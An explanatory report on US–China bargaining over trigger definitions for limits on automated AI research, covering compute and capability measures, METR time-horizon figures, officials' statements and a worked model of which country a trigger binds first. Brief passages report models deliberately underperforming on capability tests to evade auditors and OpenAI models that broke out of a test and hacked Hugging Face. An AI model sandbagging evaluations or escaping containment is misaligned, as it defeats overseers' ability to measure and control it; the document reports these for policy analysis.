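# How rival states bargain over trigger definitions for automated AI research

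## What a trigger for automated AI research is

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop better AI, including by writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. People did all of this work for most of the field's history, but the companies that build the most advanced models now give a growing share of it to those models. Some researchers, executives and policy groups want governments to agree in advance on limits that would apply once AI does enough of the work. A trigger is the condition that brings those limits into force. It has to define "enough" with a number or a test, and the United States and China, the two states whose consent matters most, have reason to prefer different definitions.

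### Why automation could speed up AI progress

AI progress depends, among other things, on how many ideas researchers can think up, code and test in a month. A model that does part of that work increases the number. This helps researchers build a better model, which can do more of the work, and each cycle may be shorter than the last. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes where this could end. A system could design and develop its own successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

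Amdahl's law limits this cycle. When one part of a process speeds up, the next slowest part holds back the whole. If coding took 60 percent of a research team's time and AI made it instant, the team would work two and a half times as fast, and better coding could not speed it up further. Anthropic has already reached such a limit. Claude writes most of its code, and human review of that code has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. How long such limits will hold is uncertain. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, studied Anthropic's research for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes its finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,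 2026) points out that outsiders cannot check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

People who want limits fear that AI systems would become more capable faster than anyone could learn to understand and control them. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. He also writes that slowing down would delay benefits such as cures for major diseases, which he expects within five to ten years. A trigger postpones the slowdown, and so the delay to those benefits, until the danger is closer. It may also win over people who doubt the danger. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The group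 notes that this rule slows progress most if AI is rapidly speeding up AI research, so a skeptic who doesn't expect that gives up little by accepting it.

The case against waiting for a trigger is that it may fire late. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out beforehand. The AI Futures Project thinks Washington could order American companies to slow down now, with hardly any preparation.

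### The four parts of a trigger clause

A trigger clause has to specify what to measure, who measures it, the threshold at which the trigger fires, and what happens then. For example, in a scenario the AI Futures Project modeled for American companies, limits begin when AI can do all of software engineering, a milestone the group calls Automated Coder. From then on, each company must use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models better.

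The clause in this example is a capability trigger because it depends on what an AI system can do in tests, in this case the share of software engineering it can do. Evaluators test a model by giving it a set of tasks and counting how many it completes. Negotiators could instead choose a compute trigger, which depends on the amount of computation a developer uses, usually in one training run. In a training run, a developer feeds data to a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. An acceleration trigger would depend on how much AI speeds up AI progress, which is closest to what people worry about and hardest to measure.

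Companies have begun to propose their own measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, and Kaplan (2026) responds for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. It leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could make a model a better researcher without changing its pretraining loss.

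A threshold of "all of software engineering" leaves open whether a company has reached it when one engineer still reads the code before it is merged. Other milestones are also hard to verify. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone at roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the world's best human team without any AI. This definition is useful for forecasting, but inspectors can't observe a company making that choice.

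The AI Futures Project wants third-party or government auditors to have the access of a privileged employee, so they can evaluate models that the company has not released. It expects companies to cheat, for instance by making a model underperform on purpose when somebody tests its research skills. To catch this, it proposes training the model briefly on research tasks to reveal hidden ability, and having AI auditors search the company's records for signs that it trained the model to fail. Anyone can download, test and modify a model released with open weights. For other models, CSET found that information on automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for example, Anthropic gives its own figures for how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI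 agents and how it divides its computing power. It plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor these figures.

The consequence affects how hard each side will fight over the other three parts. The AI Futures Project's options range from a rule on the age of models, through the 70–25–5 split, to a full pause in which companies use all their computing power for customers. Under Pachocki's proposal, a company that reaches a limit waits there until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a particular milestone. A state will argue harder over the threshold and its wording if it expects an open-ended halt than if it expects a mild, temporary consequence.

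### How far automation has gone

The most widely quoted figure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the horizon on largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the horizon was about one hour.

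METR (2026), in a March note on its method, explains how such a number comes about. Skilled people do each task against the clock, or researchers estimate how long they would take. Each model then tries each task several times, typically eight, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the chance *p* that a model succeeds is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. For a success rate of 80 percent the formula gives a task length of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6 therefore manages only tasks of about 1 hour 10 minutes at that rate. A clause that mentions "12-hour tasks" and no success rate could mean either.

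Claude Opus 4.6, the top model of March 2026, shows how much measurement error a threshold would have to tolerate. METR put its time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered the figure to 7 hours 11 minutes, so a ten-hour trigger would have fired on one reasonable count but not on the other. The statistical uncertainty was even wider, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours given in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR has since added longer tasks to the test, which the best models had nearly exhausted. Still, at the present rate of doubling, an error of a factor of two in the measured horizon shifts the trigger date by 3.6 months, a long time for a state trying to catch up.

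A second figure, for acceleration, comes from METR, which estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the speed-up. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a pace of about 1.7 times. So a trigger set at twice the earlier pace might have fired last month, but would not have if it counted only the speed-up due to AI.

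Both figures rest mostly on tasks with clear answers, which many research tasks lack. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google report from real work inside their companies, at a success rate of 80 percent. He finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. Because he tests extrapolations, his comparison does not overturn METR's own measurements, but it does suggest that a capability trigger set on benchmark tasks could fire well before AI does the equivalent work in a laboratory.

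### The staff statement of July 2026

The best-known call for limits of this kind is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July. Willison (2026) put the number of signers at 1,324 by 2 August. They include Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki and the chief research officer Mark Chen of OpenAI, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the text as companies (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

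The signers' only request is that Washington support international work on the technical means and rules that governments would need "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They explain that they are turning to a government because each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios makes the same diagnosis in its headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

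The request has none of the four parts of a trigger clause. The signers do not define automated AI development, name a level at which pacing should begin, say who would judge that the world had reached it, or specify what anyone would then have to do. They ask for tools but not for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the purpose as being able to slow development if that ever becomes necessary, and two signers could disagree completely about when that would be. A week later, the AI Futures Project had to supply its own definition of pacing the frontier before it could propose anything. It took the phrase to mean influencing when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. The vagueness of the request probably helped persuade more than a thousand employees of competing firms to sign, but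 it did not reassure everyone abroad. By September, China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic," according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

### The problem for two rival states

Whatever quantity the negotiators pick, one state leads on it and the other follows. At present the leader is usually the United States and the follower is China. The leader reaches any threshold first. If the limits then apply only to the leader, the follower can use the time to close the gap. If they apply to both, the follower has to stop below a level that its rival has already reached. The size of the gap also depends on the quantity, so a technical-sounding argument over whether to use FLOP or test scores is partly an argument about when each state has to stop.

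Each state also knows its own position better than the other's. Even when a single company has invited an evaluator in, it can be hard to tell how far along it is. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a fuller version, which Anthropic shared with METR, put the central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR used figures in that version to calculate 1.97 on one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment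 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its wider assessment was not published because Anthropic feared it would help other developers.

The Chinese and US governments would start with far less access than METR had. Each can test the other country's public models and download those with open weights, but the unreleased models that do the research stay inside the companies. A government that knows its own laboratories are close to a proposed threshold has a motive to argue for a higher one and to hide the reason. No agreement between the two countries contains a trigger for automated AI research, and their talks in 2026 have not produced one.

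## Establish what each government has said it wants

Because no agreement yet contains a trigger, a negotiator has to work out each government's position from speeches, orders, press releases and officials' remarks. Many of these came out in 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their statements often conflict, and a negotiator who gives them all the same weight will misread both sides.

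### How much weight each statement deserves

Leaders' statements rank highest, since only leaders can commit their countries to limits on AI development. Official documents come next, including executive orders, national frameworks and readouts, which are written accounts of diplomatic meetings. Semi-official media rank below these because a government can use them to test a position and later disown it. Advisers and scholars cannot commit a government, but they are often the only people who try to define the terms.

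This ordering suits China better than the United States. Xi speaks in prepared phrases, and he called for AI to remain "always under human control" in July, September and November, so the phrase is probably settled policy. Trump improvises and reverses himself, so the orders he signs are a better guide than his interviews.

One government's account of what the other wants may also be unreliable. Early on 24 September, before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also" (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Later that day, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

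Translation adds another difficulty. The state news agency Xinhua published two English versions of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), on the Chinese government's website, Xi urges the two countries to guard against the "safety risks" of AI. In Guangming Online's copy of the same report (2026), he warns of "security risks". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, but English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for accidents and loss of control, and "security" for attacks by hostile people. An American could therefore sign a clause on "security risks" thinking it meant hackers, while the Chinese text also covered a system that escapes its developers' control.

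### The United States: no pause, and limits case by case

Trump changed his tone several times in eight weeks. On 29 September, five days after the White House meeting, he said he did not want to govern AI with Xi, because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). By 9 November he was signaling openness to guardrails, according to Reuters (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). In Shenzhen he told an audience of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. He then told Fox News that he and Xi both supported safety rules and would work on reasonable ones (News Made Clear, *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety*, 2026).

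He still objected to costly rules. Asked about American legislation, he said he would not veto reasonable safeguards but opposed measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value. A trigger costs companies little until it fires, so he may find it easier to accept than a limit that starts at once. By the same reasoning, he would probably resist a threshold that American companies were about to reach.

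Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Trump chose to lead the American side of the AI talks, has been more consistent. At a public event on 8 September he rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that this argument depends on what China does. If China agreed to slow down, Bessent would lose that reason, though he might still oppose a pause. On 20 November he told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This gives him a security reason to refuse a limit that would stop the United States first and shrink its lead, though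 a limit that stopped both countries at the same moment could preserve it.

The main American document, an executive order of 2 June 2026, called for a "voluntary framework" for advanced models. The administration had not published the framework by September. The Center for American Progress, which has demanded its publication, describes it as effectively a secret licensing system. The administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. It exempted Chinese models with open weights, so those models faced fewer restrictions within the United States than American ones.

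These restrictions show that an administration hostile to regulation will hold back a model it considers dangerous, but not how dangerous a model must be before it does so. If the framework contains a threshold, it would be the natural starting point for an American definition, but Chinese negotiators cannot read it. The threshold would probably need rewriting anyway, because the known restrictions govern release to customers, and companies can automate their research with models they never release.

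American officials' aims for the talks were narrower still. At a G20 finance meeting in late August, Bessent previewed an agenda that included keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Reuters reported that Washington also wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves". Both aims concern how people use AI, and neither would limit how fast it improves.

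### China: human control and an unsettled vocabulary

Xi gave his fullest statement in July 2026, at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes. Most coverage focused on his call for openness, which many took to mean models with open weights. He also said that AI must be "secure and controllable" and asked governments to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. Some experts thought he was hinting that China might restrict its own open models if they caused security problems. Xi named human control as a goal but did not say how anyone would recognize its loss.

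China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 was published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It is not legally binding, but it treats loss of human control as one of the risks of AI and makes preventing it a principle.

The Chinese text closest to a trigger for automated research comes from a source lower in the ranking. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing company that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It uses "red lines" for intolerable levels of risk and "yellow lines" for early warnings. A treaty might similarly pair a threshold with a duty to notify. The laboratory then tested models for seven kinds of risk, one of which it called "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D". *Pacing the Frontier* concerns a similar activity, but the word "uncontrolled" shifts the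 emphasis to whether humans remain in control. A laboratory whose AI systems did nearly all the research under close supervision might stay below such a red line, even if its models were improving fast enough to alarm others. The document shows that Chinese specialists already treat automated research as a category of risk, and a Chinese delegation could cite it without appearing to adopt an American idea.

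"Loss of control" is a harder term to use because Chinese writing on the subject has no settled definition of it, according to a glossary of AI terms from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has also noted many different Chinese definitions. One writer might mean a model that copies itself to outside computers, another a model that ignores an order to stop, and a third a model that causes public disorder. The Center thinks the last possibility would worry the Communist Party most, because nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. It also suspects that Beijing expects such a model to come from a hurried American laboratory rather than a Chinese one. No Chinese official has confirmed this inference about motives. If it is right, China has a reason of its own to want limits on American laboratories, and will favor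 definitions based on what happens inside them.

Other scholarly writing is useful mainly for the grievances it lists. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai reviewed the May summit and discussed a bill in Congress to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, as well as an Anthropic paper that defended such controls. An American delegation that wants to discuss thresholds will probably hear about chip controls first.

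### The two conditions of 30 August

The most detailed Chinese demands appeared in a post on Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Officials often use the account to signal policy, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The post, titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease", set two conditions for "substantive" talks.

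The writers wanted all participating countries to jointly draw a clear line between "genuine security threats" and mere technological competition. They accused the United States of trying to make its own safety boundaries the world's default rules, and of asking China to accept an order partly defined by American companies. Definitions already written in Washington or San Francisco would therefore meet resistance whatever they contained, so who writes them is itself a bargaining issue. Beijing could accept a threshold that Chinese and American experts worked out together, even if it landed close to the American number.

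The post also demanded proof that American rules bind American companies. It said Washington should investigate its own companies, publish how their identification mechanisms work, and subject them to third-party audits before asking China to restrict models and disclose risks. The post accused Claude of covert monitoring and of exceeding the limits on user data. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Chinese officials feared someone might use Anthropic's Mythos as a weapon against China.

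The Center for American Progress argues that the United States already mostly meets this demand. State attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI, whose models broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 will require independent audits of the most advanced models starting in January 2028. The administration has also held back American models.

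That seems generous. Individual states run the investigations, the audits are more than a year away, and a foreign government can't treat a secret framework as proof of anything. Still, the gap is small enough to close. Publishing the framework would be a small concession for Washington compared with a limit on research, and some Americans are already suing to force its release.

It is unclear how firm the two conditions were. Less than four weeks after the post, China agreed to a regular dialogue on AI, although the United States had met neither condition in full. But the dialogue's task is only to "exchange views", so Beijing could still insist on both conditions before negotiating anything binding.

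### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The talks of 2026 had a discouraging precedent. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 to discuss the risks of AI, and officials met in Geneva about six months later. The Americans wanted to talk about misuse, and the Chinese about US export controls. The meeting was supposed to be the first of several, but no others followed, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). In late 2024 the two presidents did agree on human control over nuclear weapons, because the commitment was narrow and, most likely, because it described what both militaries already intended to do.

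Trump and Xi put AI back on the agenda at their May 2026 summit in Beijing. Trump said afterward that they had discussed guardrails and Nvidia's chips, according to Bloomberg's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's readout explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. The Next Web interpreted Trump's remarks as a signal about procedure, with little AI policy in them.

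The state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced the first written result. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November. The phrase "next exchange" implies that officials had already held at least one. The list includes no limits on AI development or work on definitions.

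The two sides did not fully agree on what to call the technology. The White House said that the presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that it "respects" the switch and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but Xinhua kept using "AI" for what Xi discussed. The difference matters for drafting because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A clause on "the development of super intelligence" could therefore apply to every chatbot under Trump's usage but to no existing system under the researchers' usage.

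In China's summary of the visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two presidents had agreed to use the dialogue well and to jointly prevent "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The Americans had wanted to discuss a similar subject in Geneva two years earlier. Misuse is easy for both governments to discuss because each can blame it on criminals, terrorists or the other side.

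In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi again asked for closer coordination on AI risks and for human control, and Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence. The next day, Bessent reported one specific agreement between the presidents, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, regardless of competition between the two countries. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "we didn't get into the definition".

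Both results rest on American accounts. Xinhua's reports of the meeting don't mention minimum guardrails, a rule for military operations, or what became of the dialogue's November round. China may well agree with both points, but American negotiators could not hold it to Trump's phrase at the next meeting.

### What they have said about automated AI research

Neither president addressed AI systems that do AI research in these statements, and neither did Bessent or Wang. The closest American remark is Bessent's rejection of a pause, which would rule out stopping now but leaves room for a limit that starts later and also binds China. The closest Chinese remark is the dismissal of the pacing idea as a "Cold War tactic", but that was a reaction to a proposal from American companies and need not apply to a rule that China helped write.

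Automated research is also hard to place on either side of the line that the Yuyuantantian writers want to draw. It may be the most valuable competitive advantage a country can have, and many researchers consider it the most likely route to losing control of AI. A Chinese official could say that an American proposal to limit it was meant to hold China back. An American could say the same of a Chinese proposal, with better reason, since American laboratories have automated more. A definition based purely on speed invites this accusation because the two countries are competing over speed.

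Human control is a more promising place to begin. Xi has endorsed it for AI in general, and the United States has endorsed it for military operations. A trigger based on it could fire when an AI system designs and trains its successor without a person approving the main steps. This would match Xi's existing language, and neither side would have to admit how fast it was moving. But a company could get around it by keeping one employee to approve everything the system proposed, so the drafters would have to say how much that person must understand and how often they must be able to refuse.

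Another possible basis for agreement is a Chinese suggestion, quoted by the Center for American Progress, of "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could "genuinely cause serious harm". It fits a trigger based on capabilities better than one based on computation, and joint tests would let both sides help set the threshold. The suggestion is not specific about which capabilities it covers.

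The think tank wanted the two governments to define, in September, the "genuine security threat" that would oblige them to slow AI development. It proposed that they start with a narrow definition and widen it over time. It recommended opening with an American technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, so that the Chinese side could ask questions about a real loss of control before anyone debated the term. It also called for an emergency channel, a regular working group, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents on loss of control. Washington and Beijing soon agreed to a channel and further meetings, but they did not agree on a definition or issue the statement.

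Starting with a narrow definition would take China's demand for a jointly drawn line at face value and require little of Trump, who objects mainly to cost. The agreement on nuclear weapons suggests that the two countries can settle a narrow point while they disagree about the rest. But a narrow definition would probably cover what both governments already fear, such as a model that attacks critical infrastructure or escapes from its developer. Faster research might lead to those harms, but a trigger based on them could fail to activate while AI took over most of the research. Widening the definition later would need the consent of both states, including whichever one was gaining most from the narrow version. Negotiators who begin this way would do well to set a date for the first revision and put automated research on its agenda while neither side is sure which of them the wider definition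 would hurt.

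## Work out which measure would bind which country first

Any definition of automated research will bind one country before the other, and the order depends mainly on which quantity it uses. Under a rule known as separate activation, limits apply to each state only once it crosses the threshold itself. The follower then wants a quantity on which it trails by a long way, because the leader will have to stop long before it does. The leader wants a quantity on which its rival is close behind or ahead. American negotiators therefore do best by stressing how good Chinese models have become, and Chinese negotiators by stressing how much China still lacks.

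Seven measures could plausibly serve as the trigger: the size of the largest training run, a country's total computing power, test scores, how much AI speeds up research, serious incidents, the release of open-weight models, and the copying of a rival's models. At present, a trigger based on release or copying would apply to Chinese companies first. The other five would probably apply to American companies first, by a few months to about two years.

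### Training compute and total compute

Chips and electricity leave physical traces, so an inspector can compare a company's FLOP figure for a training run with the hardware it had and the time the run took. American companies have far more chips, so they would almost certainly reach a FLOP threshold first.

A developer can stay under the threshold by dividing the work. It might count two stages of training as two runs, or spend much of the computation on a separate model used only to generate training data. The AI Futures Project foresees a version of this under its own proposed rules, in which a company has an outside firm generate the data and then buys it. Even when developers comply, better algorithms weaken the threshold, because a fixed number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Automated research leaves a wider gap, because a company can have thousands of copies of an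 existing model do research without starting a new training run.

Total compute closes that gap, since it counts all the AI chips that a country's companies hold, whatever they use them for. China also trails by most on this measure. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reported the October figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China's share was about 10 percent of computing power but about 18 percent of chips, because Chinese companies depend more on weaker chips. Epoch AI worked largely from customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan.

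Another count, by Epoch AI, gives China a smaller share. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and put the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 percent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total, and including it would raise China's share to about 8 percent.

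Negotiators would therefore have to settle several questions about a clause on total compute before arguing about its threshold. Counting chips instead of their performance nearly doubles China's share. Counting by owner leaves out much of what the leading American developers use, since OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. The most awkward question is whether to count smuggled chips. Washington would want them counted, which would bring forward the date China reached the threshold, but Beijing could include them only by acknowledging that its companies obtained them in breach of American export controls.

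However the drafters settled these points, the United States would cross first by a wide margin. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the sevenfold difference between the two countries' shares, 72 and 10 percent, equals about two years of growth, and China's share of ownership has been falling. Individual sites also differ widely. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An American delegation is therefore unlikely to accept a total-compute trigger under separate activation.

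### Test scores

American models lead on test scores too, but only by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the lag was 93 days. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so a delegation can shift the figure by a month by choosing a different date.

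Most other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January at four months on a general index of ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch published in October, puts it at six to seven months on hacking skills. The best open model in that test was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measured four to seven months on slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's center for testing AI, found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by about eight months overall.

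Each side would prefer a different test because the lag between them depends on the test. A Chinese delegation would prefer tests of hacking, where its country's models trail further and the United States would reach the trigger well before China. An American delegation would prefer a general index, where the gap is smaller, but would have to explain why its own government's estimate of an eight-month lead, though welcome in Washington, should not count. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the lag could widen to as much as nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying take effect.

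All the measured lags are based on public models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. American developers keep their strongest models private for a time, so a trigger based on public models would fire late for the United States. Chinese companies that publish their weights can hide less of their progress.

Besides withholding a model, a company can train it to underperform on the tests that matter. Scores can also overstate what a model can do. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and a White House memorandum of 23 April said that models distilled without permission only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks." If that is right, a trigger based on test scores would stop Chinese companies before their models could do the research their scores suggested. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models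 are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes the memorandum and replies that its claim is no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1.

### Two triggers compared

A simplified example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose the leader's largest training run so far used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the follower's used 1 × 10²⁷, and the largest runs in both countries grow fourfold a year. A compute trigger fires at 10²⁸ FLOP. Suppose also that the leader's best model has a time horizon of 27 hours, the figure METR reported in November, that horizons double every 3.6 months, and that the follower is four months behind. A test trigger fires at 160 hours, about a month of one person's work.

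A run of size *x* that grows *g*-fold a year reaches a threshold *T* after *t* months, and a horizon *h* that doubles every *d* months reaches a threshold *H* after *s* months, where

$$t = 12\,\frac{\ln(T/x)}{\ln g} \qquad\qquad s = d\,\log_2(H/h)$$

The compute trigger would bind the leader after about 8 months (12 × ln 2.5 / ln 4) and the follower after about 20 (12 × ln 10 / ln 4). The test trigger would bind the leader after about 9 months (3.6 × log₂(160/27)) and the follower after about 13.

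The two triggers would stop the leader within about a month of each other. Almost the only difference is how long the follower could continue alone, which is 12 months under the compute trigger and 4 months under the test trigger. These dates change under other assumptions.

| Trigger and assumption | Leader stops after (months) | Follower stops after (months) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute trigger at 10²⁸ FLOP, as above** | 8 | 20 | 12 |
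| Largest runs grow 2.5-fold a year in both countries | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Only the follower's growth falls to 2.5-fold | 8 | 30 | 22 |
| The follower's largest run is a tenth of the leader's | 8 | 28 | 20 |
| The threshold is 10²⁹ FLOP | 28 | 40 | 12 |
| **Test trigger at 160 hours, as above** | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| The follower lags by 8 months | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Both countries' horizons double every 7 months | 18 | 26 | 8 |
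| The leader has a private model 3 months ahead | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| The threshold is 320 hours | 13 | 17 | 4 |
| The follower needs a year to catch up once the leader stops | 9 | 21 | 12 |

Raising the threshold delays the limits on both countries equally, so the gap between the two dates depends on which quantity the trigger measures. This does not hold if the leader has already passed the threshold. With a compute trigger of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the leader would stop at once and the follower after nine and a half months.

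The growth rates are uncertain. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year while new chips grew 2.5-fold, as You estimates, the largest run's share of those chips would grow 1.6-fold a year, which can't go on for long. Slower growth makes a compute trigger worse for the leader, because the follower takes longer to cover the same ratio. The tenfold row agrees with a 2025 rule of thumb from Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which equated a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years. The seven-month doubling time is METR's estimate from January, before it measured the faster rate. Slower doubling also lengthens the follower's lag on a test trigger.

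The last row matters most for the American side. The four-month lag assumes that the follower can learn from a leader who keeps moving. The AI Futures Project estimates the raw American lead at four to eight months, but thinks that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that American companies discovered. If the United States halted, it estimates, China would need about a year to catch up. A trigger that stopped the leader would be such a halt, so the follower would reach 160 hours after 21 months instead of 13, and the United States would wait as long for China under the test trigger as under the compute trigger. The estimate is rough, and the group that made it wants Washington to slow down. But a halted leader gives its rival less to copy, so the example's four-month lag is probably too short.

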